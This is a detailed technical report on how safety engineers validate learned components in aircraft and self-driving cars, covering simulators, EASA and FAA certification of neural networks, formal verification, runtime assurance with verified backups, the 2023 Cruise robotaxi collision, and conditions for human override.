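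Waymo presented a simulator of this kind in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and matching data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant in the road. Other sources have plenty of video of such things, even though robotaxis have hardly ever recorded them.

A convincing clip is only weak evidence that the scene is accurate. An outsider can judge whether the elephant looks right, but not whether a real elephant would return the same lidar signal or react to the car the same way. The generator is also a trained model, and its training data has as few examples of tornadoes recorded by a robotaxi's sensors as the car's does. The car may therefore fail because the generated scene is wrong, or succeed because the scene leaves out whatever makes the real event difficult.

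Outside researchers could test this if a developer gave them access to the generator and some recordings of real rare events that were not used in training. They could recreate each event and check whether the driving software makes the same decisions in the generated version as in the recording. Matching decisions would be much stronger evidence than realistic images, though the test would cover only events that somebody had recorded.

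Generating a scene also does not show how often it would occur in reality. Testers can generate 1,000 tornado scenes without learning how often a car will meet a tornado, so they have no value of p(x) from which to calculate weights. Generative simulators are promising for finding failures, but testers need separate data to estimate how often those failures would happen.

### The assumed mix of events

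An estimate from any of these methods can be no better than the probabilities it assumes. Designers of collision-avoidance systems have unusually good data, because radar has recorded a vast number of flights. But Stroeve points out that radar had recorded too few drones, so the developers of ACAS Xu used encounter models based on aircraft with pilots on board. Drones may well encounter other traffic in different ways.

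Assumptions about how events are related can matter even more. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose a lorry crashes only if its sensors place another vehicle too far left in ten readings in a row, and each reading has a one-in-ten chance of that error. If the errors are independent, the chance of a crash is one in ten billion. If they come from a badly aligned sensor that gets every reading wrong, the chance could be close to one in ten.

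Warner and colleagues assumed the lorry's sensor errors followed a bell curve that widens with distance, rather than measuring them. They treated this curve as the worst performance a sensor's specification would allow, and argued that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. This sensibly avoids tying the results to one sensor, but it does not cover a badly aligned sensor, whose errors could each be small enough to meet the specification yet all be in the same direction.

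Stroeve's study of collision avoidance shows how a simplifying assumption about sensor errors can hide risk. Earlier validation studies, including those for ACAS Xa, usually simulated each encounter with perfect altimeters and then added a random altimeter error to the final distance between the aircraft. This method misses the effect that errors during the encounter can have on the system's advice. In one of Stroeve's examples, ACAS Xa with perfect sensors told a descending aircraft to climb, and it passed the other aircraft by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, ACAS Xa sometimes told the aircraft to descend faster, which led to a near-collision.

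Stroeve simulated 50,000 encounters of each of several types. The table shows how much the estimated probability of a near-collision increased when the altimeter errors were present throughout the encounter.

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in climb or descent only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The increases do not translate directly into real risk, because Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur. But they are consistently larger for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that its designers may have tuned it to a simulator that handled altimeter errors in the simplified way, making it less robust to real errors. If so, the simulator both weakened the design and made ACAS Xa look safer than it was. Stroeve recommends that authorities use sufficiently independent methods to approve such systems.

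Pilots' behaviour generally affected the results more than sensor errors did, and much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, the aircraft nearly collided when one pilot reacted slowly to the advisory, but passed 450 feet apart when that pilot ignored it. The earlier stress tests could not have found this case because their pilots always reacted after the same delay.

### Checking a simulator against reality

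Engineers can test a simulator by repeating real events in it. They might have a car brake hard on a wet asphalt track, simulate the same manoeuvre, and compare the stopping distances. They can also start the simulator in the conditions recorded on a real drive or flight and check whether the simulated vehicle follows the recorded path. They also need to compare simulated sensor readings with real ones, because a simulator can get the braking right and still produce unrealistically clean camera images. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between their simulator and reality.

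A simulator that matches track tests on average can still misjudge how often rare failures happen. Suppose it predicts that the gap between two vehicles follows a bell curve, and that a collision lies 4.75 standard deviations below the average, which makes it about a one-in-a-million event. If the real spread is 10% wider, collisions are nearly eight times as common as predicted. Engineers would need about 200 track runs to measure the spread to within 10%, and they would still be assuming that the bell curve holds for extreme cases they had never observed.

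Real tests can also reveal conditions that a simulator should treat separately. Reliable Robotics flew ACAS X for the FAA and collected data that a company executive said would have been nearly impossible to generate in a laboratory. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* reports that the system behaved differently near airports than en route. A simulator that matched the en route flights could therefore still be wrong about an approach to a busy airport, where an emergency landing would end.

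For the most extreme emergencies, there may be no real data to check a simulator against. After the United 232 accident, the NTSB could trust a simulator of the damaged DC-10 because investigators had checked its aerodynamics against the aircraft's flight recorder. Before the accident, nobody had a recording of a DC-10 flying without hydraulics.

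## Assuring a learned component within declared conditions

Nobody can test a learned component in every emergency, so regulators start with the narrower claim that it works in the conditions its developer has declared. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE researchers for the FAA, examines one such component, a network that helps keep an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose to the runway. A conventional flight management system compares the estimates from three cameras and tells the autopilot how to steer. The aircraft system is hypothetical, but it uses an existing network that other researchers trained on images from a flight simulator.

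### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C, the current edition of the aviation industry's software guidance, requires two-way tracing between requirements, code and tests. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that a neural network's weights do not allow this tracing.

Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. Suppose a program turns the nosewheel only if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is below 60 knots. At assurance level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, each decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false each time. If the requirements-based tests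 never reach some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

This measurement is nearly useless for a network, because its code performs the same multiplications on every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can produce 100% coverage. One picture of a clear runway at noon would pass the check without showing how the network performs at dusk. Developers also cannot write the most detailed requirements, because nobody knows how to specify the way 128 brightness values should combine into a distance. The training images take the place of those requirements.

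The gap in meeting DO-178C concerns the learned component's weights, but many of the standard's other objectives still apply. Engineers can trace, review and test the program that multiplies inputs by those weights as they would any other code.

### From the ODD to a trained network

EASA's substitute, learning assurance, is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the component meets its requirements on new inputs as well as old ones. It begins with the operational design domain (ODD), EASA's term for the conditions in which the learned component is designed to operate. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, explains the distinction in detail. "Daylight landings on paved runways" might be precise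 enough for the aircraft, but the network's developers need ranges for the sun's angle, the contrast of the markings, dirt on the lens and distance from the centreline, and they need to know how often each value occurs.

They then check their data against this list. The data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if their proportions match real operations. The runway network's developers used 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, split almost evenly between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The images cover all four conditions, but they are representative only if a quarter of landings happen at night. Engineers can correct the proportions by giving some results more weight, but this does not fix the lack of variety in location. Every image shows the same simulated runway in Washington State, so even with more images of it, the data would not support an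 ODD that includes other airports.

Developers train the network on the ground, and its weights stay fixed in service. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality team hold the final test images and never show them to the developers, who might otherwise adjust the network to suit those images. They argue that a regulator needs to trace only the finished network and this test set. EASA wants a record of the whole process, from raw data to final model. This takes more work, but it is easier to justify for rare conditions. If someone mislabelled the few images of a flooded runway in both the training and test sets, the network could learn the mistake and still pass the test.

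EASA also expects developers to put a number on generalisation, meaning how well results carry over to new images from the same conditions. One method uses the training results and the size of the network. Count an estimate as an error if it is off by more than a set amount. With 95% confidence,

Error rate on new images ≤ error rate in training + √[(ln M + 3) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training images, and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The runway network has only about 2,300 weights. If each uses 32 bits, M is about 2 to the power of 73,000, and with 179,327 images the square root comes to 0.38. The formula therefore allows a network that makes no errors on its training images to be wrong on up to 38% of new ones.

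A separate test set gives a much tighter limit, because the network was not fitted to it. By the rule of three, 26,396 independent images without an error would put the error rate below about one in 8,800. Durand and colleagues use an illustrative limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, which would take 30,000 independent approaches without a miss to demonstrate, but successive frames from a single runway are far from independent. Both calculations also assume that new data come from the same mix of conditions as the test data, so neither applies outside the ODD.

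Robustness is a separate requirement. A network's estimate of the aircraft's position should not jump from 1 metre left of the centreline to 5 metres right because of a little noise in the image. Developers test robustness with blur, tilt and other disturbances, or try to prove it mathematically.

EASA also asks for an explanation of the network's outputs, for instance heatmaps of the image areas that most affected an estimate. Durand and colleagues consider this unnecessary for certification, because regulators already accept hardware based on its performance and network designs change too fast for anyone to study each one. Performance tests show how well the network works in the tested conditions. But engineers might see from a heatmap that the network relies on a line of bushes beside the runway, and so learn that it will fail at other airports before anyone has tested it there.

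### Why the process is a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to those of each part, and the right side runs back up through tests of the parts, the systems and the whole aircraft. A learned component adds a second V, making a W. Developers collect data, train the network and verify it on ground computers in the first V, then install it in the aircraft's equipment and verify it again in the second.

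The verification must be repeated because the installed network may behave differently. An aircraft's computer has less memory and power, so engineers may have to round the weights. The software that prepares the images can also change. For the runway network, it crops and shrinks each picture and adjusts its average brightness to produce an 8-by-16 grid of brightness values. If the aircraft's version adjusted the brightness slightly differently, a correct network would receive unfamiliar inputs. After any later change to the equipment, the developer must work out which evidence is still valid.

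In service, a filter can block images unlike the training data, though such filters have limits, and the aircraft records data for later investigation. The GE study also requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would catch a broken camera system if all three estimates disagreed, but it would not catch three copies of the same network making the same mistake in low sun.

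The operational design domain (ODD) partly fills the role of traceability. If a requirement covers wet runways, a reviewer can find "wet" in the ODD, the wet images in the training data, and the error rate on wet test images. In conventional software, the reviewer could also find the lines of code responsible. With a learned component, the reviewer can trace the requirement no further than the test result, so unwanted behaviour stays hidden unless a test image happens to trigger it.

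### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers state a property, which consists of a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs. For the runway network, they might require that the estimated position move by less than half a metre if each brightness value in a given image changes by at most 1%. A verification tool then searches the range for an input that breaks the limit. If it finds such a counterexample, engineers can run the network on it to see the failure. If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. The tool may also run out of time before doing either.

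The difficulty comes from the simple switches inside most networks. A common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a very small network with one input, a, between 0 and 2:

Output = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Bounding the two terms separately only shows that the output is at most 2, because the first term can reach 2 and the second can be 0. The engineers can prove the tighter limit by splitting the range of a into two cases. If a is at most 1, the second term is 0 and the output is a. If a is greater than 1, the output is a − (a − 1), which is 1. If the limit were 0.9 instead, a = 1.5 would be a counterexample, because it gives an output of 1.

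Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that avoids most of these cases by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks of this size, built to approximate the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, while using far less memory. For the networks they checked, Reluplex proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds, the network never advises that the drone is clear of conflict. It found a counterexample to another property, about when advice to turn gently left could change.

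A proof of this kind covers only the property and the ranges that engineers wrote down. It does not show that the advised turn is sharp enough, or that the drone's sensors measured the other aircraft's position correctly. It may also assume exact arithmetic, while the drone's computer rounds its results.

Network size is now less of an obstacle to formal verification than Durand and colleagues suggested in 2023, when they described verifiers as slow and confined to small networks. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, can prove some properties of image networks with millions of weights, and the 2022 competition included a network with about 138 million. Defining the properties to prove is harder. Engineers can easily define "every brightness value within 1%", but nobody has a formula for every picture of a runway in fog. Durand and colleagues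 point out that most methods deal with small changes to individual pixels and miss changes in brightness or scale. A network proven stable around each of 10,000 clear images could therefore still fail in mist.

### Rules, standards and first approvals

EASA's guidance sets objectives and leaves the methods largely to developers. To find workable methods, EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, with Airbus Protect and two French partners. EASA is also writing formal rules, and its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had yet to publish its responses in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). It plans another proposal for individual areas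 of aviation.

Industry is writing the detailed method. In 2019, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to draft a document known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds guidance for machine learning on top of DO-178C, which still governs the code. Pai (2023) explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the first edition would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that it is limited to assurance levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

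The standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter after a consultation drew extensive comments. As of early October 2026, neither body appears to have announced publication. According to EUROCAE, the target for a companion report on reinforcement learning, which many decision-making systems use, is June 2027.

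Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the FAA, which thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants measurements of the network's precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes and behaviour outside the ODD, along with evidence that the data cover the valid inputs. Both kinds of evidence are useful, since tests can share a flaw with the training data and a careful process can still produce a poor network. But companies may have to satisfy two regulators separately, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

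The FAA has so far worked through individual projects. Collins proposed a small network, at level D, that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, but that agreement did not approve a product. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois says the first will likely be a system that warns pilots they may run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Neither agency appears to have publicly confirmed a completed approval. The cruise-level network and the runway warning leave the action to a pilot, so approving them would provide little direct evidence about a network that steers.

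### Overarching properties

The GE study tries a route that does not depend on DO-178C's objectives. Its basis is three overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve unconventional software:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete compared with what is wanted.
- **Correctness:** the implementation matches that definition under foreseeable operating conditions.
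- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues break each property into claims that a developer must support with evidence. Intent requires, among other things, that the training data suit the foreseeable conditions. Correctness requires tests on data that the training team has not used. The researchers assigned the runway system to level A, at which EASA will not initially accept a learned component, because they judged that losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic.

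Innocuity is the hardest of the three. Engineers cannot identify and remove weights that serve no requirement, as they can with code. Paul and colleagues instead ask the developer to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then prevent each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that receives its output.

The study acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. It is hard to prove that the list is complete, and in most practical cases the foreseeable conditions are unlimited. The network may therefore receive a normal image unlike any in its training and give a wrong answer that no requirement on the network could have prevented. Other equipment then has to catch the mistake. The study usefully describes what a level A argument would have to contain, but it does not collect the evidence for one, and it is not FAA policy.

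### Emergencies and the edge of the ODD

The runway network shows how little we can infer from a result in one set of conditions about performance in another. Its developers trained a separate version on images from each type of lighting, and one version on images from all of them. The table gives some of the average squared errors that Paul and colleagues report, with position and heading combined. Lower numbers are better.

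| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning version had good results in all three daytime conditions, so a developer who declared a daytime ODD for it would have seen no problem, but its error at night was about 45 times its error in the morning. Training on all four conditions, including 45,118 night images, greatly reduced the night error but left it almost five times the morning figure. Night is also an ordinary condition that a simulator can produce on demand.

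Smoke drifting across the runway is harder to prepare for. If the developer leaves smoke out of the ODD, the filter should reject the images and the network should give no estimate. The GE study's hazard analysis lists that outcome as a failure too, because an aircraft that loses its steering guidance may leave the runway, as may one that receives the wrong guidance. Three cameras do not help if the smoke hides the runway from all of them. The ODD limits what the developer has to prove, but the aircraft still has to stop safely, even in the version of the hypothetical system that has no human available to take over.

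If the developer includes smoke in the declared conditions, the data must include it too. Smoke is so rare that a network could fail in it every time and still meet an overall failure limit. The regulator would therefore have to set a separate limit for smoke, and the developer would need enough smoky landings to show that the network meets it. Engineers could stage some of these landings by blowing smoke across a closed runway, and could tilt the camera to imitate a collapsed nosewheel. Staging smoke, tilt and darkness together at many airports would take far longer.

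Some emergencies, however, leave a component within its ODD. A pilot's collapse does not change how the runway looks, so evidence from ordinary landings applies to the alignment network as long as the aircraft arrives at a normal speed and angle. For a narrow task with measurable inputs, developers can therefore define the ODD by those inputs, such as contrast, speed and camera angle, instead of by the causes of emergencies. United 232 would still have been outside such an ODD, because it arrived too fast and barely under control. A component that had to decide where and how to land such an aircraft would also need an ODD that covered damage nobody had prepared for.

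## Handing control to a simpler, verified system

A developer who cannot prove that a learned component, such as a neural network, will act safely can use it as the main controller and add a backup that is simple enough to verify. A runtime monitor checks the main controller's behavior, and a switch can pass control to the backup when necessary. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Auto GCAS on the F-16 works in a similar way, with a human pilot as the main controller.

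### The switching rule

The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a "safe set" containing only states from which a given controller can keep the system out of danger indefinitely. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the system. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup's command.

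Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 metres per second squared, so it needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres

to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, in which time the car covers 1.5 metres. At 26 metres from the obstacle, the main controller asks to hold its speed. That would leave 24.5 metres, which is enough, so the monitor allows it. At 24.5 metres, holding speed would leave only 23.0 metres, slightly less than the 23.25 the car needs. The backup takes over and stops the car with just over a metre to spare.

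This rule limits what the main controller can do, however badly it behaves. If the car starts in the safe set, any command that would take it out is rejected before it takes effect. The backup then takes over from inside the safe set, where engineers have already proved it can keep the car. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Because the proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, the developer can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and a network that constantly triggered the backup would make the car useless.

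The usual design requires engineers to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant in which the backup is also unverified. The backup proposes a sequence of commands leading to safety, which the decision module checks and stores. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. Engineers therefore need to trust the decision module, but not either controller.

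### Control barrier functions

Switching suddenly to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and may surprise the driver behind. A smoother method adjusts the main controller's commands as the car approaches the edge of the safe set. Engineers describe that set with a function h, which is positive inside it and zero at the edge. For the car, leaving out the brake delay,

h = d − v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the deceleration the brakes can deliver. Here h is simply the distance to spare. To stay safe, the system must never let h fall once it reaches zero. A control barrier function extends this condition to the whole safe set:

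dh/dt ≥ −k × h

Engineers choose the positive constant k. The distance to spare may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the distance does, so the distance never becomes negative. A function h is a control barrier function if the system always has at least one command that meets the condition. In this example, full braking always meets the condition because it leaves h unchanged.

A filter passes the main controller's command if that command meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. The table shows the filter's limits for the same car at 15 metres per second, with k set to 0.5 per second.

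| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare (h) | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 41.25 m | Acceleration of up to 2.25 m/s² |
| 40 m | 21.25 m | Braking at 1.75 m/s² or harder |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | Braking at 3.75 m/s² or harder |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | Full braking at 6 m/s² |

For a car with many constraints, finding the nearest acceptable command means solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticises this method for the computing it takes and for "chattering", or rapid flipping between commands. It presents Simplex as the better choice for systems with little computing power or time to react. Simplex can also chatter if control returns to the main controller as soon as the danger passes, so some designs keep the backup in charge until a separate release condition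 is met.

### When the backup meets ice

The proof is only as good as its model of the car. On ice, the same brakes might manage 2 metres per second squared:

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 2) = 4.5 + 56.25 ≈ 61 metres

A monitor that assumed a dry road would still not switch to the backup until the obstacle was 24.5 metres away. The backup would then brake as designed, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. Until it switched, the monitor would have calculated that the car was safe. A backup verified only for dry roads is out-of-distribution (OOD) on ice, even though it contains no learned component.

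Engineers can avoid this by proving the backup safe for a range of conditions, but the safe set then shrinks to what is safe in the worst of them. If the monitor always allowed for ice, the car would have to keep 61 metres clear at 15 metres per second, even on a dry road. With only 23 metres clear, it would have to slow to about 9 metres per second. The car could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the limit, but the proof would then depend on a detector that can be wrong. Hard braking also gives the most information about grip, and by then it may be too late for a new limit to help.

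The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, points out that a monitor needs a specification precise enough to check. It can check that an autopilot stays inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, but not that a classifier has correctly identified a bluebird. If a learned vision system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same system will calculate that the road is clear. Engineers can give the monitor its own radar, but they then have to show that the radar detects pedestrians reliably enough. Runtime assurance works best when the danger depends on something simple sensors can measure, such as height or speed.

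### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM, an American standards organisation, first approved it in 2017. ASTM wrote it for drones but says parts of it may suit aircraft with pilots. The main controller is a "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices. Vukas, Torens and Wilber, who work for the FAA, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing, call the approach a certification strategy for functions that may not be certifiable by traditional methods.

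Four other components surround the complex function. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch selects which function's output the aircraft uses. Developers must build these four to the level of rigour set by the safety assessment, which depends on the harm the complex function could do. For GE's hypothetical runway system, where wrong steering could be catastrophic, the four components would probably have to meet level A, although the network itself would not.

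ASTM also requires developers to calculate where the protection applies:

Coverage = (conditions in which some recovery function works) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. A monitor that works in all weather and a braking system verified for dry roads together cover only dry roads. ASTM requires the system to operate only within this coverage, and the standard does not address operation outside it. Developers must also account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent chattering. The standard also describes a scenario in which the recovery function activates but cannot keep the aircraft within its limits, and it classes this as a failure of the whole system.

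Auto GCAS, which ASTM uses as a worked example, is the strongest operational evidence for this approach. But its record comes mostly from human pilots who lost consciousness or awareness, and a neural network may fail in other ways. In 2023, DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran trials in which learned controllers flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. Safety pilots on board could switch the controllers off but did not need to, which is encouraging for the controllers but leaves the backup untested.

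### Stopping as a safe state

A backup needs a safe state to put the system in. For a driverless car, this is usually a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked at the roadside. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates the safety of this condition. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal, and a car stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine may be more dangerous than one that keeps moving.

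Aircraft cannot stop in flight, although a helicopter or a drone that takes off vertically can often land nearby. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane could fly in a safe circle instead. Circling gives a pilot or remote operator time to think, but only while the fuel lasts, and an aeroplane whose engines have failed cannot hold its height. The nearest equivalent to a parked car is an aeroplane stopped on a runway, and most of an emergency system's job is to get it there.

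The difference also affects the proof. Engineers can check a backup by simulating its whole manoeuvre from the current state and confirming that it ends somewhere safe. The car in the example stops in 2.8 seconds. An emergency landing may take 20 minutes, during which the wind can change and another aircraft can block the runway. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions can become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

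### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a minimal risk condition made an accident worse. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. The times below come from Koopman's reconstruction, which draws on investigations that Cruise commissioned.

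| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, but the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a fault response, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

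The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The wheel-slip response probably prevented worse harm, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise (2024) published the findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used by the collision software detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a less serious one. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on its map. A side camera showed the pedestrian's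 feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The fallback worked as its designers intended, but it acted on wrong information about where the pedestrian was. Pulling over requires a correct map, a clear path and an accurate account of the collision, almost none of which is needed to stay still. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known that some impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

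Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving, and that no car should move after a crash until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way. Waiting would clearly have been better here, but a car that stays put after every bump will sometimes block an ambulance.

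Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said that a car with the new software would have stayed still, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. That corrects this particular response, but the summary includes no independent test of the new software, and Cruise has since ceased operations.

### Emergencies with no simple response

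The case for a verified backup is strong when the danger comes from the learned component itself. If a network steers a healthy aircraft towards a hill, the backup can save it with a simple climb, and nobody has to explain why the network failed. The regulator can concentrate on a small amount of equipment that engineers know how to assess.

The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set, but many emergencies begin when an outside event suddenly pushes it out. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, citing a calculation in the same report, replies that it would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. If Exponent is right, no backup could have guaranteed safety by that point, and the remaining task was to limit her injuries. The switching rule doesn't help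 with that, because it only separates safe states from unsafe ones.

On flight 1549, any backup would have had to choose between a runway that might be out of reach and a river. A verified controller could have held a steady glide, but choosing where to glide was the difficult part. United 232 was a harder case because losing hydraulics disabled the controls that any ordinary backup would have used.

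Mehmood's variant offers a partial answer, because checking a plan can be much easier than making one. A learned system could propose a landing site, and a verified checker could confirm that the aircraft can glide that far and that the runway is long enough. This would help in some emergencies that have no prewritten response. But the checker would need an accurate model of the damaged aircraft, and it could not easily confirm that a stretch of river is free of boats.

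ASTM also permits designers to make a person the backup. Yet in ASTM's own Auto GCAS example, the pilot is the unassured part, because a licence does not fully account for the ways people fail. The person's delay also adds to the stopping distance. If someone took 5 seconds to brake, the car travelling at 15 metres per second would need about 98 metres to stop on a dry road instead of 23.

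## What a person needs in order to override in time

Some kinds of override take much less knowledge than others, so how far a designer can rely on a person to step in depends partly on which kind the design requires.

### Four kinds of override

A veto blocks an action before it begins. Garmin Autoland allows one by pausing before it takes control. A stop ends an action already under way. Redirection gives the machine a different instruction but leaves it in control, while a takeover returns direct control to the person.

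| Kind of override | What the person must know | What the person must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | That the planned action is wrong | Nothing, if waiting is safe |
| Stop | That the current action is wrong | Nothing, if the machine can stop safely |
| Redirection | Which other action would be better | Check that the machine carries it out |
| Takeover | What is happening and how to do the task | Do the task, perhaps until the emergency ends |

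A robotaxi passenger who cannot drive could still use a stop button. An aeroplane in flight has no equivalent, because someone who disconnects Autoland has to start flying immediately.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the city's firefighters may try several kinds of override in turn when a driverless car is in their way. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the operating company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each failed attempt takes time that the crew needs to fight the fire.

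### Five conditions

For any kind of override, the person has to notice the problem, understand it, and have enough time, enough skill and a working control. An emergency can prevent an override from working by removing any one of these. The crew of United 232 had 44 minutes and great skill, but almost nothing to steer with. Cruise's remote staff connected to their robotaxi within seconds of its collision, but the car was already moving again.

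If each of the five conditions holds in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five hold together in only 77% (0.95⁵). To match a fallback that works 99% of the time, a person would need each condition to hold in 99.8% of emergencies. If the conditions tend to fail together, all five hold more often, up to a limit of 95%. But the failures then concentrate in the worst emergencies, such as a cockpit full of smoke, where the instruments are hard to read and little time remains.

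### Meaningful human control

The five conditions describe a person at one moment. In 2018, prompted by the debate over autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader test. It sets two conditions for human control over a machine to be "meaningful".

The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the machine. That person must understand what the machine can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

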